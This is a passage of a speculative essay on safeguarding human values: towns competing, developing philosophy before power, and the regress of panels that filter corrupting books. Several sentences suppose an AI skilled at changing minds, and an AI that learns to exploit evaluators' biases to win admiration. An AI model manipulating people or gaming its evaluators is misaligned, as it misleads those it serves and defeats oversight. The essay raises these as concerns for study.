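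A compromise is to allow the kinds of competition that do the least damage. Towns could compete to be good places to live rather than to win wars. If some towns raised children in families and others raised them in nurseries, people could move to whichever they preferred. But this would reward towns for appealing to adults, and young children don't choose where they live.

### Learning to think before gaining power

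All these arrangements would work better if people were better at philosophy. Some writers on AI therefore argue that it matters which abilities improve first. Suppose nobody had invented nuclear weapons, and someone built an AI that was superb at designing them but only slightly better than people at everything else. Even if the AI did exactly what its owners asked and everyone preferred a world without such weapons, once several countries had it, each would be afraid not to use it.

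AIs may become skilled at changing people's minds long before they can help people change their minds for the better, because they get clearer feedback on whether someone's mind has changed than on whether the change was good.

The proposed remedy is to put more effort into philosophy, especially into understanding how people do it well. An AI that had learned to do philosophy could then help work out what is good, without anyone having to program it with the answer first. One objection is that philosophers have argued about what is good for thousands of years without much agreement. Supporters reply that this is a tiny amount of thinking compared with what computers could eventually do, and that people have spent far less effort on understanding how to do philosophy than on looking for answers.

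It would be hard to know when the remedy had worked. Even philosophers, who are good at evaluating arguments, judge two trolley cases differently depending on which they see first. An AI trained to produce arguments that philosophers admire might learn to exploit such weaknesses. Testing it on questions with known answers, such as those about past mistakes in logic or science, would help catch bad reasoning, but wouldn't show whether the AI had good judgement about values.

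People could put off redesigning their minds until they better understood what they would be giving up. Alternatively, emulations of a few people could live together in a familiar virtual town, safe from manipulation, and try stranger experiences only when they felt ready. They would still have to judge when they were ready, and a mistake would be hardest to notice just after they had made it.

### Who watches the filter

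People have to run each of these safeguards, and their values can change too. The clearest case is the panel that reads new books, because it has to read corrupting ideas in order to block them. Suppose the panel reads ten corrupting ideas and blocks nine, and each idea has a 5% chance of corrupting anyone who reads it. An ordinary islander reads only the one that gets through, so her risk is 5%. A panel member reads all ten, so her risk is about 40%, and she also decides what everyone else may read.

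The islanders could have each panel member read only a tenth of the books, or choose members by lottery for short terms. They could also set up a second panel to inspect the first, but it would have to read the same books or rely on the first panel's account of them. It would also need its own inspectors. In the thought experiment about ghostly copies, this need leads to an endless army of supervisors in which nobody may act until their own supervisors arrive.

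AIs could do the reading instead, but somebody would have to tell them what counts as corrupting. The AIs would then protect either the present assembly's values or the founders' mistakes, depending on which group supplied the definition.

Several groups could instead inspect each other in a circle, so that none of them has the last word. Each island could publish a list of the books it had blocked, and any other island could read the books and object. This would catch a panel that had become corrupt on its own, but not an error that all the islands shared. If every panel member on every island had grown up in a nursery, they might all think it obvious that a book praising parents' love for their own children belonged in the locked room.
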